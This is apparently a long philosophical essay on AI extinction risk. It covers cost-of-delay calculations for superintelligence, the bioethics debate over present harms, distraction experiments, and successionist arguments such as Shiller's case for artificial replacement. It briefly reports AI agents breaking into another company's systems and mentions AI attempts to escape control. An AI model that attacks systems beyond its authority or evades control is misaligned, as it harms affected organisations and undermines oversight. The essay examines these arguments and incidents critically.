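The cost of delay can be checked without most of Bostrom's assumptions. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *D* the number who will die in a year. Let *a* be the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented, and *c* the amount by which a year's delay cuts the chance that AI kills everyone. Delay saves lives on balance when

*c* × *N* > *a* × *D*.

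This is the inequality from the discussion of precaution, with lives as the unit. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year. If AI would prevent every death, *c* must be more than 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold is a tenth of that, or roughly one chance in 1,300. (Both figures are slightly too high, because people whom AI saves this year gain nothing if the launch kills everyone. If the risk after the delay would still be 20%, the first threshold falls to about 0.6 points.)

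Whether a year of research could achieve this depends on the initial risk, and estimates of that risk vary enormously. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay cuts it by one percentage point, which saves 82 million expected lives, while AI could have prevented at most 62 million deaths that year. If the risk is 2%, the same research saves only 16 million expected lives, and delay is a mistake if AI would have prevented more than about a quarter of the year's deaths. The same comparison applies to each further year, and delay becomes harder to justify as the remaining risk shrinks.

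The calculation also shows a problem with Bostrom's timing model, which assumes that one person in 40 dies every year so that people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people who have 40 years left will die near the end of them, so waiting a year or two is much less dangerous than the model implies. If the formula uses the real death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. At the real death rate, immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6%, compared with about 19% on Bostrom's figures.

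### Years of life and future people

So far every death has counted equally. But most people who die in an ordinary year are old, and extinction would kill children too. Suppose AI could cure whatever kills people this year without stopping ageing, so that each person it saved gained an average of 15 years. Each victim of extinction would lose an average of 40. If we count years of life instead of deaths, the threshold drops from 0.76 points to about 0.28.

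If AI could stop ageing, however, the difference in age would hardly matter. An 80-year-old who died just before the launch and a child who died because the launch went wrong would each lose about 1,400 years. The threshold would return to about 0.76 points. The prospect of very long lives therefore makes the case for launching eventually much stronger, but it makes a year's delay no harder to justify than it is when we simply count deaths.

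Chan and Harris wouldn't count years. They think that death, for the person who dies, is like losing everything one has. A millionaire who does so loses more than a pauper in one sense, but both lose everything. On their view, the threshold stays at 0.76 points regardless of age.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, and their lives count as much as present ones, extinction would mean the loss of about 108 billion lives. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by as little as 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work found that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal view, if they make extinction less likely. His 2026 paper leaves out that view, under which the case for haste is weakest.

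Someone with a person-affecting view can resist this. Chan and Harris point out that we can harm people who don't exist yet, since a slow poison put into a reservoir today could kill people two centuries from now. But those people will exist when the poison harms them. After extinction there would be no later people to harm, so the example doesn't show that their absence would be a loss.

Counting future people can also favour speed, because something other than AI might destroy humanity during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching AI with the ongoing risk of other catastrophes, which superintelligence might remove. In this model, waiting makes sense as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch proportionally by more than the chance of another catastrophe that year. If pandemics and nuclear war together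 had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, research would have to improve the odds by more than about 0.1%. That is a small improvement, but Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than is good for humanity.

### There is no single patient

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, so the earlier objection about imposed risk applies here too. A more specific problem with the surgery comparison is that the people on the operating table have different illnesses.

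For someone who cares only about her own survival, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than her chance of dying that year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country would accept the delay for a cut of 0.07 percentage points, but an 85-year-old, whose chance of dying within the year is about 9%, would not accept it even for a cut of five points. The 0.76-point figure is an average that fits hardly anyone. Half the world is younger than about 31, so most people's threshold is well below it. A delay could therefore cause more deaths overall and still be in most people's interest.

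Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than others, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward. He rejects the objection that the old have already had their share of life while the young stand to lose theirs, partly because old people themselves don't seem to agree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

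That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't entitle them to risk a 20-year-old's life. A dying patient can accept a risky bypass because the operation doesn't endanger healthy people. Old people may also want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom notes that the grandchildren may want to hurry to help their grandparents.

### Would the benefits come?

Nobody can estimate the benefits of superintelligence from past cases, the way a surgeon can estimate how often a bypass succeeds. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argues that people who promise enormous benefits from superintelligence are making extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence. It mainly criticizes the proposal to accept more climate damage now in the hope that a superintelligence will repair it later.

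The Stellenbosch argument starts from the observation that intelligence consists of many abilities rather than one quantity. A bat and a chimpanzee are good at different things, and neither would gain much from the other's abilities. A machine with every possible mental ability might solve any problem that can be solved, but nobody knows how to build it, and its calculations might take too long to help. A more limited machine would be easier to build but might lack the abilities a problem requires. Besides, poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require billions of people to act against their short-term interests, and a cleverer plan doesn't make people do that.

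The draft's claim that there was no good reason to assume fluency in language would lead to scientific creativity has dated, because AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. The point about coordination is stronger, and it applies to medicine as well. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although drugs have been able to cure it for decades. A superintelligence that discovered a cure for ageing would not necessarily get it to these people, so *a* could be well below one even if the science succeeded completely.

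Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible don't help either side. If there is only a one in five chance that anyone can build it, the expected lives saved and the expected lives lost both fall to a fifth, and the break-even point doesn't change. To weaken the case for haste, a sceptic has to argue that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone might still fail to cure them. That is plausible, since a cure has to work in nearly every patient and then reach them, while a disaster doesn't require that precision.

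### Cures from narrower systems

If AI systems built only for biology could develop the same medicines, fewer people would die because of a ban on superintelligence, and there would be less reason to risk building it. In the break-even calculation, *a* should therefore include only the deaths that superintelligence would prevent and narrower systems would not. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, and narrower systems would prevent four-fifths of those, *a* is one tenth, and the threshold is again about 0.08 points.

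Bostrom accepts the principle. In his example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence will cut death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people.

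Medicines invented by a superintelligence would presumably need trials too, but delaying its launch would still delay the cures. If they would arrive ten years after the launch, launching a year later would bring them a year later, too late for the people who died in that year. If trials are what holds medicine up, however, governments could save lives now, even during a moratorium, by speeding up trials of the drugs that scientists and present AI systems already propose.

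It is uncertain what narrower systems can achieve. Designing a drug for one protein is a narrow task, but reversing ageing might require a system that can read all of the biological literature, plan years of experiments and direct laboratories. Such a system would be hard to distinguish from the ones a ban is meant to stop. The Statement on Superintelligence would not affect most medical AI. A ban on training any larger general model would affect more of it, so its supporters would have to justify more deaths from delayed treatment.

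## Put present harms before extinction

People who want to hurry and people who want to wait both treat the chance of extinction as a main consideration. Many bioethicists think this distorts the ethics of AI by drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and four co-authors set out that view in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024. One of the co-authors, Vardit Ravitsky, heads The Hastings Center.

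They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare. A fruit falls on its head, it concludes that the earth is ending, and it starts a stampede that nearly carries all the animals into the sea. The tale is a good warning about panic, but the hare is mistaken, and people dispute whether those who fear extinction from AI are mistaken too.

### Who is raising the alarm

Much of the alarm comes from the technology industry, and Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest there. In such a conflict, a secondary interest, such as profit, tends to bias judgement about a primary one, such as the ethics of a product. In a shorter article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues also complain that catastrophizing "sells too well" and steers investors toward philosophers who study distant threats.

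Two commentaries in the journal's December 2024 issue addressed this point. Corsico (2024), in *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics*, argued that readers are entitled to know an author's circumstances when these significantly affect the argument, which is why journals publish declarations of interest. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, accused longtermists of a "nifty trick" in which they let uncertain benefits for an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people today. Tumilty added that the result often seems to suit longtermists' own status, power and profits.

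If the worry is that companies shouldn't run the debate about their own products, it is sound whether or not AI is dangerous. A drug company shouldn't decide whether its own drug is safe, even when it is right. But a conflict of interest doesn't show that a warning is false. It matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, though anyone can check an argument without knowing who made it. Corsico himself notes that journals often hide authors' names from referees.

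Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive would warn of extinction 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. A listener who thought the danger 10% likely before the warning should then raise that to 25%. But if warnings attract investors, and the executive would therefore give one 80% of the time even without any danger, the listener should raise it only to about 11%. The executive's interest means the warning provides almost no evidence of danger, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 10%.

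It isn't obvious that these warnings serve the companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. Some of the best-known sceptics have also come from industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted attention to go to current problems rather than speculation about the future. A Google vice president co-wrote Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which argues that flawed and not very intelligent systems are more likely to cause mass deaths than a superintelligence. On the other side, Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the restrictions that the sceptics oppose. Dismissing everyone who has an interest would therefore exclude most of the people in this debate. Testimony is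 worth more from someone like the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticize the industry freely.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded an existential risk centre at Cambridge, thinks critics attack motives too readily. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, which killed seven people in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's boosters fail. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation, and their own managers overruled them. Price concludes that decision-makers should ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. In the case of AI they sometimes do, because an executive warning of extinction may also be raising money for a larger model, while the shuttle engineers had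 nothing to gain from a delay.

Jecker and colleagues also think the people who warn of extinction are too narrow a group to speak for humanity. They trace many of the warnings to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using the best available evidence. They quote a magazine's description of the typical effective altruist as a university-educated white man in his twenties, living in North America or Europe. They add that a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found African and South American countries unrepresented.

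Such a group is likely to overlook things. An average American household could generate a data point every six seconds in 2018, according to a report that Jecker and colleagues cite. The average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. Developers who train systems on such data will therefore miss what Mozambicans need. But a group that overlooks some dangers may still be right about another, and extinction would kill people in Mozambique too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a more careful criticism, accepting that existential risks shouldn't be "downplayed entirely" but objecting to wealthy people in the global North ranking them first "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere.

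### People harmed now and people who may never exist

The present harms of AI are well documented. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and recommended different treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. Police forces and courts have used racially biased systems to predict crime and sentence people. In 2023 an American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Jecker and colleagues argue that a fair transition to a society full of AI has to deal with such harms, particularly harms to people who were already disadvantaged.

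They blame longtermism for making these harms look trivial. If the measure is the total happiness of everyone who will ever live, a biased hiring program hardly changes the sum. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view would shift some resources from the global poor to preventing extinction. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* that, at its most extreme, the reasoning might permit or even require people to neglect or destroy much of present humanity for the sake of enough potential people. Many critics find this absurd.

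These are serious objections to longtermism, but worry about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone now alive would be a grave danger even if we didn't count future people. Many of the dead would belong to the groups Jecker and colleagues want to protect. So a critic who puts extinction second on grounds of justice has to argue that the chance is very small or that nobody can usefully reduce it.

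MacAskill compares longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thanked. Jecker and colleagues reply that those campaigners fought injustices of their own time and helped the generations that came next. They also claim here that AI can't wrong people by preventing their existence. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction would violate the rights of the unborn, but it doesn't address the impersonal view, on which extinction can be bad even if it wrongs no one, and it doesn't apply to the people whom the machines would kill.

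Law and colleagues propose a "multigenerational bioethics", which would consider present needs and future risks together and draw on several ethical traditions. Jecker and colleagues suggest one such tradition, the African ethic of *ubuntu*, which they describe as a "family first" ethic that allows some partiality toward people alive now. Yet they also cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought a sense of family that includes past and future generations. Anyone who sees family this way has a strong reason to care whether future generations will exist.

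### Other catastrophes and lost benefits

Jecker and colleagues list nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes as things besides AI that might end civilization, and assume that each is at least as likely as AI to become an existential risk. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about the others.

However, governments could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons rather than less about AI. A consistent policy can also treat equal dangers differently if one is much easier to reduce. Preventing superintelligence may be easier than nuclear disarmament, because countries already own thousands of warheads and nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. Jecker and colleagues also say that the other risks are "conspicuously absent" from most discussions of AI and extinction, but a few pages earlier they quote the 2023 statement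 that puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Their point about how the risks interact is better. AI might speed up research on green technology, or it might use so much energy that it worsens climate change. They would favour policies that reduce several risks at once, and suggest it may be best to begin indirectly, by building trust and shared institutions among countries.

Jecker and colleagues also complain that warnings about extinction leave out what AI could do for people. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help. All three involve narrow systems, which a ban on superintelligence would still allow. The paper anticipates this reply and answers that it may be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous. That is true of a system meant to reverse ageing, but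 much less so of a program that screens for antibiotics.

Jecker and colleagues' concern for lost benefits is in tension with their concern for present harms. If a hospital waits for diagnostic software to be thoroughly tested for bias, some patients will go without it in the meantime. Jecker and colleagues want to balance benefits and risks, but they don't explain how.

### A wide-angle lens

Given these arguments, their recommendation is surprisingly moderate. They propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside present harms, other existential risks and the benefits of AI. They even suggest how to reduce the danger, using a formula from hazard analysis:

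risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

A safety culture in companies would reduce the hazard, building safety into systems early would reduce exposure, and preparing for crises would reduce vulnerability. Because the formula multiplies its terms, halving any one of them halves the risk. But preparation may achieve little against a superintelligence, since it is hard to prepare for an opponent that can outplan everyone. More of the reduction would then have to come from lowering hazard and exposure.

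Ravitsky evidently sees no contradiction between the article and concern about extinction. She, Singer and colleagues introduced the journal issue on preventing existential risks that followed the bioethicists' meetings in Montenegro.

Other commentators, in abstracts on PhilArchive, disagreed about how to use the attention that extinction attracts. Leonard Fleck agreed with Jecker and colleagues and called the focus on speculative risks "ethically distracting and ethically dangerous", especially in health care. Hongnan Ye argued that health inequities are urgent whether or not anyone develops more powerful AI. Aorigele Bao and Yi Zeng proposed using the attention to draw people into AI ethics as a whole. They also noted that extinction dominates the conversation but doesn't receive a matching share of money and practical effort.

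If Bao and Zeng are right, extinction has drawn media attention away from other problems but not much funding. Jecker and colleagues replied to the commentators in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024). They accepted many of the points and concentrated on the tension between existential risk and justice for people living now. Corsico had described this tension as part of a larger shift within bioethics.

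### Charismatic threats

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) offers a psychological explanation of why extinction by AI gets so much attention. Nicholas Agar, who defended moderate enhancement, and Vilaça borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders to whom followers attribute exceptional powers. Conservationists already apply it to species such as the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça think superintelligence is a charismatic threat, largely because of Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, while climate change, like the mole-rat, lacks charisma.

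The order matters because each person has what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry". More worry about one danger tends to mean less about another. Agar and Vilaça extend the idea from individuals to humanity. Eight billion people can worry about many things between them, and a cancer researcher can leave the climate to others, but their total worry is still limited.

They then distinguish two kinds of causes that change how much people worry. An *intrinsic* cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that the climate is warming faster than expected. An *extrinsic* cause, such as a frightening film, changes how much people worry without providing evidence. They illustrate this with *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity. The series may have made viewers worry more about fungi, but only evidence such as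 a documented infection in mice would have justified the added worry.

An extrinsic cause can also bring worry closer to the right level. Agar and Vilaça admit this about climate change, where they think a good film could make up for the threat's lack of charisma. So Skynet has made people worry too much about AI only if they would otherwise have worried the right amount or more. Knowing this requires an estimate of the danger, and Agar and Vilaça write, "We offer no such analysis here." They still conclude that people tend to overestimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. Their argument gives people a reason to distrust their fear, but no way to judge how much fear is warranted. Charisma might even reduce worry, since people who associate a danger with *Terminator* may dismiss it as science fiction.

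By their own definition, some of the causes have been intrinsic. They allow that ChatGPT's achievements justified a bit more worry. The 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems also gave new evidence about how AI behaves.

Agar and Vilaça point out that many terrible things are possible, such as an alien invasion fleet arriving in 2030, and that mere possibility doesn't justify much worry. Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price takes the airline rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could end the species. Price doesn't think this rule requires preparing for aliens, because people should rely on experts to decide which unlikely disasters to consider. Leading computer scientists warn about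 AI, while no comparable group of astronomers warns about an alien fleet.

For threats that nobody has thought of, Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance". An insurer lists everything that might ruin a holiday before setting a premium, and humanity should similarly list the ways it might die out before deciding how much to worry about each. They would ask people far from Hollywood, for example in Tonga, where Agar heard people discuss their future in ways that were new to him. (Vilaça has a separate dispute with Torres about extinction, in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*.)

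### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is partly psychological, and researchers can test it. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

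Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

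As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Those ratings changed as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
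| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Even a simple average of the two impact results gives a fall of less than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

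This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry, because people using rating scales can give every danger a ten. A tougher test would make them divide a fixed budget among the dangers. The experiments also measured reactions to one short reading session, whereas critics worry about years of coverage and about what legislators, funders and journalists do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

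The evidence about institutions is more anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy and draws politicians' attention to future risks. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues judge the claim that extinction distracts from present harms "largely unsupported", though they concede that some trade-offs may exist and that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk.

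Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion after reviewing 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and they think such speculation harms efforts to regulate the AI that exists. To show its influence, they note that the president of the European Commission repeated the 2023 extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, and that campaigners helped draft the bill that California's governor vetoed. They also credit the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into US policy. This example is strange because Andreessen wants AI development to go faster, as their description of him as an accelerationist implies.

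These examples show that politicians listen to warnings about extinction, but not that they neglected anything else as a result. A critic would need to find a measure against present harms that failed because time or money went to preventing extinction instead. The veto of a bill about catastrophe can't be such a case, because that bill wasn't a measure against present harms.

Some work addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing and near-future systems could add to existential risks from other sources. Jecker and colleagues warn, for example, that misinformation could help a pandemic spread. An independent evaluator with access to a company's models could check them for both bias and attempts to escape control. But removing prejudice from training data, which Swoboda and colleagues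 mention, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator with a small staff would have to decide how much of that work to do, and the decision would depend on the size of the risk of catastrophe.

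## Create artificial successors, as a duty or as a fallback

Nearly everyone who debates how much attention human extinction deserves assumes it would be a loss. A smaller group thinks the end of *Homo sapiens* could be acceptable, or even good, if the right machines succeeded us. Some would deliberately cause human extinction, while others want the machines ready only in case humanity is dying out anyway.

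### From *Mind Children* to the "worthy successor"

In *Mind Children* (1988), excerpted on organism.earth, Hans Moravec predicted that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Machines would become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human culture would then no longer need human bodies and would pass from one generation of machines to the next.

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) roughly estimated when computers would match the brain's speed, starting from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. A million fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise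 and got ten trillion instructions a second. Because computing was becoming a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. Supercomputers reached it earlier than he expected, soon after 2000, but speed alone did not make them intelligent.

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Moravec said the robots would be a continuation of us and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does. He was using "us" broadly, since *Homo sapiens* would still be gone. He also hoped to join the machines, because he did not want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk.

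Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls a machine that deserves to replace humanity a "worthy successor". The journalist Sigal Samuel attended his invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it for now but AI might carry it much further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept the death of every human being. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they have learned from human writing.

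Faggella should not be satisfied with that, because a system could learn from everything people ever wrote without being conscious. Libraries also preserve human writing, but few people would find everyone's death acceptable just because the libraries survived.

### Inevitable does not mean good

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, thinks humanity will hand over to its successors whether it wants to or not. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, records his argument:

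1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

The first premise is true but proves little, because countries that disagree about almost everything can still agree to forbid one thing, as most have done with biological weapons. The fourth premise doesn't imply that everyone else disappears. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That overlooks the species humans have hunted to extinction, but many weaker species do survive alongside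 humans. Even if every premise were true, the argument would not show that machines will replace humanity, because its conclusion allows for augmented humans.

The argument also doesn't show whether succession would be good. Sutton accepts this and told Patel that there could be good outcomes and bad ones. Yet he encourages people to be proud of it, and ranks designed intelligence with the appearance of stars, planets and life as a great stage of the universe. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". This doesn't follow, because something inevitable can still be terrible, even if resisting it may be pointless. For example, the Sun will inevitably make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody has to embrace that.

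Sutton is also optimistic because he thinks humanity has a poor record and people could choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, whatever the family connection. A successor's character therefore matters more than its ancestry. Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, since people can't refuse something that nobody can prevent.

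The online essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas spread for psychological reasons. People who build AI, it says, are torn between fearing what it may do and wanting to be on the right side of history, and successionism relieves the tension by casting them as heroes. This may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that their view is wrong.

### Shiller's argument

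The philosopher Derek Shiller makes the most careful moral case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics* in 2017. He argues that people should choose replacement once they can, but he doesn't claim that it is inevitable.

He makes two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. He defends this only briefly, arguing that engineers already reproduce some of what neurons do, that neurons seem to control behaviour, and that we attribute experiences to animals whose behaviour resembles ours and results from similar processes.

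The second assumption is that builders could fairly easily leave out human defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made life pleasant. As a result, people grow old and ill, want things they can't have, and are often cruel. A designer would not need to copy any of this. The assumption looks less safe now than in 2017, because AI companies train their systems largely on human writing instead of choosing each trait. For example, OpenAI's agents have a tendency to attack other companies' computers, which OpenAI did not choose to give them.

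Shiller then builds on a principle that most people accept, his *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*: we should not improve our own lives if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. By this principle, Parfit's Depletion policy is wrong. Under the corresponding *Future Beneficence Principle*, we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, again even if our choice affects who will exist.

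Shiller thinks that the difference between harming people and failing to help them disappears in the far future, which would answer the natural objection that harming is worse. Theft leaves you worse off than you were, unlike a stranger's failure to give you something. But people born centuries from now have no earlier condition to compare, and under a different policy other people would have been born instead. So a rule against lowering their welfare can only mean that we shouldn't choose a future with less welfare over one with more, which amounts to a rule in favour of choosing more. He also considers measuring harm against the course history is already taking, but doubts that history has a definite course when so much depends on the choice itself.

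His second argument for treating the two principles alike is that nearly every large policy will have some good and some bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything. This argument falls short, because someone can accept that benefits may have to offset harms and still deny that we must make sacrifices to create benefits where there is no harm to offset.

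The philosopher Julian Savulescu defended a similar idea about parents in 2001. Under his principle of *procreative beneficence*, people should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He was thinking about medical choices in ordinary reproduction, such as choosing between embryos. Shiller applies the idea to the choice between human and artificial offspring, and thinks it makes no moral difference that one is made of silicon. He also relies on his own principle because the benefit could go to every later generation, not only the next.

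Extending Savulescu's principle to artificial successors is a larger step than it looks. A couple choosing between two embryos will have a human child either way, and the species continues. The principle also applies to people who have already decided to have a child, and it doesn't tell them to have as many happy children as they can afford.

Put together, the argument is this:

1. People will be able to create artificial beings with much better lives than human lives.
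2. The same resources would support these beings more efficiently than they support humans.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low.
4. Humanity could die out in reasonable comfort, so the cost would be low.
5. So once such beings are possible, people should arrange for humanity's extinction and devote its resources to them.

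### What he does not ask for

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who oppose it, and he doesn't want anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could be replaced within a generation or die out gradually, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether anyone is strictly obligated to bring this about. People may be entitled to have human children because of a right to decide about reproduction, and humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

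These limits make the proposal much less alarming, but also much less likely to succeed, because without force humanity would go extinct only if almost everyone in every generation agreed to it. If each couple had one child, the population would halve every generation, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Seven-eighths of the resources would become available within the first three generations. But if one person in a hundred refused to take part, and these families had three children per couple in every generation, their population would grow from 80 million to more than ten billion in 12 generations.

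### A worked example

Suppose the same resources can support either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 60 each or 20 billion artificial beings with a welfare of 90 each. The numbers are invented, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living. The table also includes two other futures for comparison.

| Future | Population | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 billion | 60 | 600 billion |
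| Artificial beings only | 20 billion | 90 | 1,800 billion |
| Artificial beings and a few humans | 19.8 billion and 0.1 billion | 90 and 60 | 1,788 billion |
| Perfected humans only | 10 billion | 90 | 900 billion |

The artificial world is ahead by 1,200 billion. This is a reason for replacement only if several other things are true.

*An outcome can be better without being better for anyone.* As with Depletion, the choice determines who will exist, so a strict person-affecting view gives us no reason to prefer either world. On an impersonal view, the artificial world is better, whether we compare totals or averages.

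Someone could object to Depletion and still believe that nothing requires there to be future people at all. That position is little help here, because somebody exists in both futures. Even if there were only 10 billion artificial beings, a principle that prefers better lives in populations of equal size would choose them over 10 billion humans. To resist, one has to explain why the principle applies when both populations are human but not when one of them is artificial. (A person might say that human beings may favour their own kind, but Shiller compares such attachments to biases about sex and race.)

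*The artificial beings really have lives that go well.* Unconscious beings have no welfare, so if the artificial beings might be unconscious, their total welfare has to be multiplied by the chance that they are conscious. If that chance is one in three, their expected total is 600 billion, the same as for humans. If it is lower, the human total is larger. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so this uncertainty could postpone replacement for a long time.

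*There is no room for both.* If resources that humans don't need could support the artificial beings, people could create them and let humanity continue.

Even when the two compete, the total gives little support to human extinction. In the third row, 100 million humans keep 1% of the resources. That world has 99% of the gain, and human extinction would add only the remaining 12 billion. The numbers therefore strongly support giving artificial beings most of the resources, but even a small reason to keep humanity going would outweigh the case for giving them the last 1%.

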